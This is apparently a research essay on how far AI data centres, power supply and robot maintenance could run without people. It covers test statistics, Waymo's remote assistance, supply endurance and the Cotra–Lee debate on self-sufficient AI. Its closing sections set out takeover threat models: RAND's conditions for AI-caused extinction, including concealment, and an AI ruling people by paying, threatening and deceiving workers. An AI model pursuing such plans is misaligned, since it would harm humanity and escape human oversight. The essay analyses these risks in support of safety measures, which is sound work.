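The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 3 ÷ T limit used earlier for controllers comes from the same reasoning. A site that needs λ interventions a year on average will need none in T years with probability e^(−λT), which is 0.05 when λ is about 3 ÷ T. A year with no interventions is therefore still consistent with an average of three a year, and showing that the average is below one takes about three site-years with none.

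Good sites would often fail this test by bad luck. A site that needs help once every four years on average has only a 47% chance of going three years without an intervention. A longer test can allow some interventions. Ten site-years with no more than four interventions would also show, with 95% confidence, a rate below one a year, and the same site would pass that test 89% of the time.

Several sites can share the testing if they all run the same software. Twelve sites would collect three site-years in three months, but they would miss most of the seasons and much of the yearly maintenance. They might also share a software flaw that had not yet appeared. An owner could keep a library of past faults and replay them after every software update. This would catch some new mistakes, but the earlier site-years still would not count for the new version.

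### Events too rare to wait for

Operating experience accumulates too slowly to show that the rarest events are rare enough. If an owner's limit is less than one hall gutted by a battery fire in 5,000 site-years, proving that a site meets it from experience alone would take 15,000 site-years without such a fire.

Engineers can instead divide the event into parts and test each one. If records from other sites showed that a battery catches fire once in 100 site-years, the site's defences would have to contain at least 49 fires out of 50. A test team could set fire to real batteries in a copy of the battery room. If the defences contained 150 fires in a row, the team could be 95% confident that the defences fail less than one time in 50. This would be expensive but possible. The calculation does not hold if one event, such as a short circuit that also cuts power to the water pumps, can both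 start the fire and disable the defences.

Testers can introduce many other faults on the running site:

- block a valve, or make a thermometer read 2°C too low
- loosen a transceiver, or leave a puddle under a pump
- cut the main network, or shut off the gas for ten minutes
- tell the AI agent to open the wrong breaker

Someone outside the project should choose the faults at random, without warning the developers. The first trials should take place while staff are present, and later ones after they have left. Some trials should combine several faults, because AI agents have done much worse when faults overlap.

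Some tests would damage the site if repeated often enough to show that it is reliable. Showing that a black start works more than 99% of the time would take about 300 successful starts, and each one wears the turbines. Testing the steps separately makes more sense, for example by opening and closing a spare breaker thousands of times, with a handful of complete black starts to check that the steps work together.

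Fault injection tests only the faults somebody has thought of. Amazon's and Facebook's long outages came from combinations of faults their engineers had not foreseen, so a site would still need the year of ordinary running.

Finally, the owner should publish the log. Each entry needs the time, the first alarm, the software version, how the software responded, and anything a person did. The owner could withhold details that would help an attacker, but should still publish the number of interventions.

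### Driverless cars as a precedent

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took five years to move from demonstration to public driverless service. According to Waymo (2020), a blind man named Steve Mahan took the first ride in a self-driving car on public roads in Austin in 2015. The company began carrying selected passengers near Phoenix in 2017. In 2020, before the public launch, 5% to 10% of its rides had nobody at the wheel, and the passengers on those rides had signed confidentiality agreements. Waymo opened the driverless service to the public on 8 October 2020.

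Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had 3,000 cars in February 2026. Each week, they drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides. A fleet of this size collects evidence far faster than a data centre can. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the 3 ÷ n rule, about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that driverless cars have fewer of them, and the fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks. By June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 95% fewer of these crashes than Waymo would expect from human drivers.

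But a crash rate doesn't measure how often the cars need help. About 70 people are on duty at any time to advise them, or one for every 43 cars. These workers are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They answer requests from the cars but don't steer them. A car sends a request when its software is uncertain, usually gets advice within seconds, and can reject the advice. Waymo says the car resolves the question on its own most of the time. A separate team in the United States deals with crashes.

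Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops in California between July and September in which remote staff helped a Waymo car. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. At the average mileage of Waymo's February fleet, each car would have nearly one such stop a day. A data centre that needed help as often would have over 300 interventions a year, though some of these stops would not meet the definition of an intervention. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) points out that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help.

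The same filing describes a shortage of remote help during a power cut on 20 December 2025, which put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. This caused little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

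Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the area stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve the cars after the rest. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, reports that emergency dispatchers faced long waits when they contacted Waymo, and that driverless cars directly affected three fire department responses. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power.

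One remote operator overseeing 20 unstaffed data centres could be overwhelmed in the same way, so the acceptance test should include faults at all 20 sites at once.

Public records of remote help remain incomplete. When California's Public Utilities Commission drew up new reporting rules, it noted that companies had not been required to give details of stoppages. It now collects much more data, but Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles*, found the published versions heavily redacted because the companies claim confidentiality. US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies in 2026, and all refused to say how often remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

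May Mobility, one of the seven, argued that companies measure such help differently, so the numbers could mislead. This is a fair objection to comparing companies, but a common definition would address it better than withholding the numbers. Another company, Motional, said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Its letter, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also published, doesn't give the total number of interactions, so we can't tell whether its cars need less help overall.

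The number of requests for human help is also a poor measure of how good the help was. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A data centre's log should therefore include human actions that made things worse.

None of these figures includes the physical work that keeps the cars on the road. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker who cleans up after Waymo's passengers. Waymo removed the driver's job first and kept the depot workers, much as a self-operating data centre would still have technicians.

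### Sites said to run without people

TechTarget says that fully automated data centres still don't exist. *Dark Data Centers* (2026), published by Delta, which makes power and cooling equipment, claims that "dark" data centres "operate stably in an unstaffed state". "Unstaffed" here means only that nobody is in the building, so a site could fit this description even if remote operators stepped in every hour.

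Microsoft's seabed data centre comes closest to passing. It lost only 0.7% of its servers in 25 months, well within the 2% that the illustrative rule allows. But 25 months may be too short to rule out a need for 1.4 physical interventions a year, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a log of what its staff did over the network.

Among power plants, Volkswagen's has the longest stated limit on unattended operation, at 72 hours. One run of that length without remote help would show only that the plant needs less than one intervention a day.

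### The best record for each job

The longest records of unattended operation come from software and from hardware that nobody tried to repair. The published evidence on physical repairs is mostly short trials with people watching, and we found none for generators.

| Job | Best documented record and conditions | Human help | What a year unattended would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the cooling | Google's program, nine months of reported results at working data centres | staff could switch it off, interventions not published | 12 months at full load, including the hottest days |
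| Run the generators | Volkswagen's plant, up to 72 hours | people elsewhere set the output | 8,760 hours with at least five of seven units running |
| Restart computing jobs | Llama 3 training, 54 days on about 16,000 chips, 419 unexpected stops | significant manual work for three stops | about 8,900 interruptions on 50,000 chips |
| Resolve faults that ordinary software can't | best agent on SREGym, 78.5% of single faults repaired in a test system | none reported | 98.4% of about 64 a year, to leave one for people |
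| Reseat, clean and replace transceivers | Microsoft's robot, 25 of 30 reseatings with loosely spaced cables | researchers ran the trials | about 14,000 jobs, including cleaning and replacement in dense cabling |
| Tolerate broken servers | Microsoft's seabed site, 25 months, six of 855 ordinary servers failed | no physical help, remote help not published | AI servers, of which four to ten a day may break |
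| Maintain pumps and electrical equipment | Oseberg H oil platform, 6 to 12 months between visits, very little equipment | crews do the repairs | about 315 jobs |
| Maintain and repair gas turbines | no robotic repair found | people do the repairs | about 29 repairs and 29 planned jobs |
| Restart after a blackout | no unattended restart of a comparable site found | people inspect equipment and authorise steps | a restart that works at any time, though the site may need one only every two or three years |
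| Contain a battery fire | Daejeon, where the automatic gas system was ineffective | more than 200 firefighters | defences that have contained about 150 test fires |

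## Supplying fuel, parts and robots without people

The acceptance test allows deliveries of parts by lorry and gas by pipeline. If those deliveries stopped, even a site that had passed the test would run for only a few days on the supplies it could reasonably store.

### What runs out first

Dividing each stock by its rate of use gives the time the supply lasts. The table assumes that robots do all the repairs at the illustrative site and that all outside supplies, including gas and mains water, stop on the same day. All the stocks are assumptions, and so are the rates of use for gas, water, coolant and robots. The rates for chips, transceivers and filters match those used earlier.

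| Supply | Stock | Rate of use | Stock lasts | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline gas | none | 600 tonnes a day | minutes | turbines stop or switch to diesel |
| Diesel | 437,500 gallons | 219,000 gallons a day | 2 days | all computing stops |
| Water for the cooling towers | 10,000 tonnes | 3,600 tonnes a day | 3 days | chips have to switch off |
| Servers with eight chips each | 125 | 4 to 10 a day | 2 to 4 weeks | computing capacity shrinks |
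| Water-treatment chemicals | one month's supply | continuous | 1 month | scale and slime reduce cooling |
| Robot joints | 50 | 160 a year | 4 months | robots drop out one by one |
| Turbine repair parts | one each of 30 kinds | 15 a year | about 1 year | power runs short |
| Transceivers | 2,000 | 2,000 a year | 1 year | the site loses 1% of them a year |
| Coolant | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes a year | 1 year | leaks slowly empty the loop |
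| Robot batteries | 13 | 13 a year | 1 year | robots work for less time per charge |
| Turbine air filters | 7 sets | 5 sets a year | 17 months | turbines lose output |

Fuel runs out first. Pipeline gas is hard to store in large amounts, so the site would depend on turbines that can also burn diesel. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) says the company's data centres keep enough fuel to run their backup generators for up to 48 hours. According to Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series*, a 500 MW data centre would need 1.75 million gallons of diesel, or 219 truckloads, to run for two days. The illustrative site generates 125 MW, so it would need a quarter of that.

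A bigger tank would help only until the generators fail, which happens after an average of 42 days without repair. Running them for that long would take about 9.2 million gallons of diesel, enough to fill a tank 50 metres across and 18 metres high. Delivering it would take around 1,150 truckloads.

Gas supply is reliable while people run the pipelines. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* cites a pipeline industry figure that about 99.8% of the gas promised under firm contracts arrives. If the missing 0.2% came as complete stoppages, the illustrative site would lose its gas for about 18 hours a year, which two days of diesel could usually cover. Enchanted Rock sells gas-fuelled backup power, so it has an interest in favouring gas over diesel, but its warning about diesel seems right because hospitals and data centres all need the same fuel trucks in a regional emergency. Uptime Institute's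 *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) also reports that war in the Middle East raised diesel prices by up to 40% in the United States and up to 80% elsewhere.

Cooling water would last only a day longer than the diesel. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 MJ of heat, so removing 100 MW takes 42 kg a second, or 3,600 tonnes a day. Dry coolers would avoid the need for this water, and solar panels with batteries would avoid the need for fuel. A site with both could run for months without deliveries, so anyone designing for endurance would start with them.

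### When only the lorries stop

If gas and mains water instead kept flowing but nobody delivered parts, the spare servers would run out within a month. After that, the site would lose computing capacity only gradually. The lack of parts would threaten the generators more than the servers.

A site can run out of a turbine part it needs while most of its spare parts are still on the shelf. Suppose that half of the 29 or so generator repairs a year need a new part, and that the site stocks one each of 30 kinds of part, all equally likely to fail. On average, the site would first lack the part it needs at the seventh or eighth of these repairs, after about six months, with more than 20 parts still in stock. After about a year, three turbines would be waiting for parts and the site would be short of power.

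Robots could delay this by taking parts from the first turbine they can't fix. The owner could also use failure records from many sites to stock more of the parts that fail most often. Neither would help if a new defect broke the same part in all seven turbines.

### Robots that repair robots

The repairs and planned jobs counted so far would take roughly 20,000 hours a year, if each of the 58 generator jobs takes 100 hours. Tripling this to allow for slow robots, failed attempts and inspection rounds gives about 160 hours a day. If each robot works 16 hours a day and charges for the other eight, ten robots could do the work, provided they never broke down.

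When robots do break down, other robots have to spend time fixing them. The number the site needs is

N = W ÷ (A × (1 − r ÷ m))

where W is the number needed if none ever broke down, m is the average number of working hours between breakdowns, r is the robot-hours each repair takes, and A is the share of time that a robot is not out of action. The table assumes that each repair takes 20 robot-hours and puts the broken robot out of action for two days.

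| Working hours between breakdowns | Share of work spent on other robots | Robots needed | Breakdowns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 11 | 60 |
| 200 | 10% | 13 | 320 |
| 112 (one week) | 18% | 16 | 630 |
| 40 | 50% | 36 | 2,900 |
| 25 | 80% | 114 | 11,700 |
| 20 | 100% | no number is enough | |

Robots that break down once a week could therefore keep one another working, and it would take only five more of them than of the best robots in the table. Supplying their parts is the greater problem, because they break down ten times as often as the best robots.

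The estimate of 160 joints a year assumes 200 hours between breakdowns and a new joint in half of the repairs. Once the 50 spares were gone, the robots could start taking joints from robots that had broken down. A two-armed robot might have 14 joints, so one with a single bad joint could supply 13 good ones, about a month's worth. The fleet would then shrink by roughly one robot a month. If the remaining robots worked on the generators first, the robots and the turbine parts would both last about a year.

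A very small fleet could also lose the ability to repair itself. If it takes two robots to repair a third, a site with only three robots, each breaking down every 200 working hours, would on average have two broken at once after just over three weeks. The last robot could then repair neither, and robot maintenance would end permanently. A fleet of 13 would almost never reach this point through separate failures, but a bad software update could stop all 13. The owner could keep three robots switched off, with an older version of the software, to rescue the others.

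### The industries behind the parts

A site that made its own parts would need machine tools, metals and chips, which in turn depend on foundries, chemical plants and mines. Some of these industries already struggle to keep up with demand. According to the US National Association of Manufacturers' *Behind-the-Meter AI Projects Surge in U.S.*, a shortage of gas turbines has led data-centre developers to use ones designed for aircraft and cruise ships.

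In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, and she would like somebody to replace this guess with a detailed map of the industry. If she is roughly right, data centres account for very few of these people. At 65 to 130 people per site, a thousand sites like the illustrative one would employ at most 130,000, or about 1% of ten million. Removing everyone from data centres and their power plants would therefore leave AI almost as dependent on people as before.

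Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI covers the whole supply chain. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) explains that if everyone died, the AI systems would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants. The systems would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and prepare for dangers such as solar storms.

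If people died while they were still doing the work at power plants, even AI that could do all this might not be able to build and deploy robots before the power failed. Cotra expects companies to automate quickly once they can, and thinks regulation and habit will delay them by a couple of years at most. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether the last few human workers can be replaced.

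### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance of it within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies, especially their hands, are still far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds Rodney Brooks's argument that there is little data to train robots on because no sensors can yet record what human hands feel.

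Cotra leans towards thinking that robots are limited mainly by their brains. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the best evidence for her view. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work if a good enough mind controls them. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch.

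But those examples don't show that crude hands can do every job in a chip factory or down a mine. A skilled person could test this directly by remotely operating a robot on tasks that its software fails. If the person succeeds, the software is at fault, but if the person fails too, the robot's body is probably at fault. Microsoft's team could repeat its transceiver trials this way.

Lee accepts that robots' poor hands might not matter much, because if robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

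### Whether robots last long enough

Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts, with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. He thinks production costs will fall fairly predictably once a working design exists, but that nobody can say when robots will become easy to repair. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

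Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver food along pavements. Six years ago the robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held them back, though he admits he doesn't know exactly why. The example shows that a working robot can spread slowly, but it is weak evidence about the role of breakdowns.

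Durability matters less when the workers a robot replaces are expensive. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing people paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work. If it had to be scrapped after one week, it would have saved only about $5,000, far less than its price. But if someone could fix it on the spot for $500, it would still be a bargain. Lee describes robots that have to go back to the factory whenever they break, and his objection is strongest for those. Robots that can repair one another would remove much of the problem, as long as somebody supplied the parts.

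### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know details such as which setting keeps a particular machine from going wrong. An AI that inherited the factories could have the same trouble.

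Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating those specialists' work is profitable. Cotra also argues that more capable AI should be able to work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

Lee and Cotra disagree about how profitable the automation would be. Lee doubts that replacing workers would make a chip factory run much faster, and suspects that most of its routine work is already automatic. Cotra expects the pressure to automate to come from a need for more factories, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, can supply. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable. But if scarce expertise limits how many can be built, robots that only carried boxes and tightened bolts would not help much.

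An AI could learn slowly only if its existing chips lasted long enough. If chips fail at 24% a year, the lower of the two IBM-based rates, half would be gone in about three years and 99% in 19. At 3% a year, close to what Microsoft measured for ordinary servers on land, half would still work after 23 years. An AI population could also switch most of its chips off to save them for later. It would not survive decades of relearning at the 24% rate, but it might at the 3% rate if it had solar panels or another power source it could maintain.

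An AI might not have to rebuild today's industry either. Companies choose production methods that make chips cheaply in huge numbers, but an AI with no competitors could accept slower and simpler ones. It could also salvage hundreds of millions of chips from old houses and data centres. But robots built from salvaged parts would probably be less precise than the robots that built them, and each generation could be worse than the last.

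### How many robots and how many people

If manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots this year, roughly the number Cotra mentions, and double production every year, they will have built about ten million after ten years and 80 million after 13. Ten million robots working around the clock at human speed could replace about 40 million people working 40-hour weeks. Yearly doubling would be just fast enough for Cotra's forecast if all the robots lasted, worked as fast as people and went to the right industries. Specialised machines would reduce the number of humanoids required, so the calculation doesn't rule out her forecast, but it leaves little room for delay.

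Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of most jobs, with a person nearby to do the rest. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and only needs someone to bring it parts. This arrangement could be very profitable but still leave AI dependent on people.

The remaining work would also be scattered. A mine in Chile needs somebody on site, and a cable in a crawl space needs somebody who can get into that space. If the supply chain had 100,000 places that each needed one person present at all times, it would need about 500,000 people, because covering each post around the clock takes about five.

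For this reason Cotra would track weaker milestones, such as how many people a given AI population needs (a million, 100,000 or 1,000) and how much those people have to know. An AI with the expertise could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, as Meta's managers reportedly hope to do with "smart hands" in data centres.

Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. He guesses that the AI would still need tens of millions of people. Cotra also gives a figure of tens of millions, but hers is the number of people AI needs today. She finds it plausible that millions of robots could do the work with only thousands of people in peripheral roles, but Lee does not.

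Over the next two or three years, Lee and Cotra would both watch the number and quality of humanoid robots that companies make. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair, and rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. Cotra would also look for better robot hands and general-purpose robot software, and would move her forecast to a later date if the software stagnated.

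If specialised machines took over more and more of chipmaking and power generation while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Tracking whether the number of people still working in these industries was heading for zero or levelling off would do more to settle the disagreement than counting robots.

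### A biological route

Cotra thinks that instead of large numbers of metal robots, AI might use tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Highly intelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop these machines. The machines might eventually replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and the AI might run on them. It would then no longer need the supply chain of mines and chip factories.

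Fast copying from common materials is possible, because living things do it. *The industrial explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of fruit flies, which take seven days to grow from egg to adult at 29°C. Since a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, two flies could in theory become 202 in eight days. But flies can't follow arbitrary instructions, as Forethought acknowledges, and nobody knows how to design an organism that could look after a power plant or do the work of a chip.

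Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find something eventually, but thinks it could take decades. Cotra says it's hard to show that the chance is very low. Neither gives a separate probability for this route, so it isn't clear how much Cotra's ten-year forecast depends on it.

### How fast an automated industry could grow

Forethought and Binder ask what happens after AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. Their answers help estimate how quickly a self-sufficient industry could grow, but not when the necessary AI will arrive.

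According to Forethought, the value that US manufacturing adds in a year is about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that added value went into new equipment, the industry could double in roughly two years. Better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less. This estimate is rough, partly because it treats a factory that makes biscuits as if it could make machine tools.

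Binder uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it produced. Output would double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people instead, doubling would take 20 months. The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them.

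Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is a good argument about growth while people are alive, but it doesn't help an AI without them, because the economy would stop if nobody could do the remaining task.

### Surviving without maintainers as a condition for extinction

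In 2025 a team at RAND, a US policy research organisation, examined whether AI could wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they first hypothesised that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat. The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They found that engineered diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone, but that either method would be immensely hard to carry out.

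The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers", in the report's words as given by The Sociable

The last condition follows from how extinction would have to happen. A disease would miss isolated communities, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to find these survivors after society had collapsed, when nobody was delivering fuel or repairing generators. On the assumptions used here, the illustrative site would have shut down two days after its gas supply stopped.

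This condition is less demanding than Cotra's because the AI would only have to outlast the survivors, not grow forever. A stockpile of chips with solar power might be enough for some years. The greenhouse gas route would require much more, because the AI would have to keep a chemical industry running to produce a few hundred million tonnes of gas.

Cotra makes the related point that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. That would deter an AI that wanted to survive, but not one that didn't care about surviving or wrongly believed it was self-sufficient.

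### Power over people whose labour it needs

People could lose control to AI without going extinct. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. She therefore argues for putting safety measures in place before AI becomes self-sufficient.

A ruler can depend on people's labour and still have power over them, as dictators do with farmers, soldiers and engineers. Workers can use that dependence only if enough of them refuse together, and an AI could make this difficult by paying some, threatening others and deceiving the rest. Many might not know whom they were working for. A technician who receives a work order to replace a pump can't easily tell whether a person wrote it.

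People would have less leverage as automation advanced. Binder points out that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that states funded by oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens. He is writing about human rulers with automated industries, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI.

The number of workers AI needs matters well before it reaches zero. Cotra warns that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. If one person in 10,000 were willing to help an AI that had seized power, it would have about 800,000 helpers worldwide. That would be too few for an industry that needed tens of millions of workers, but far more than enough for one that needed 10,000, with the AI telling each of them what to do.
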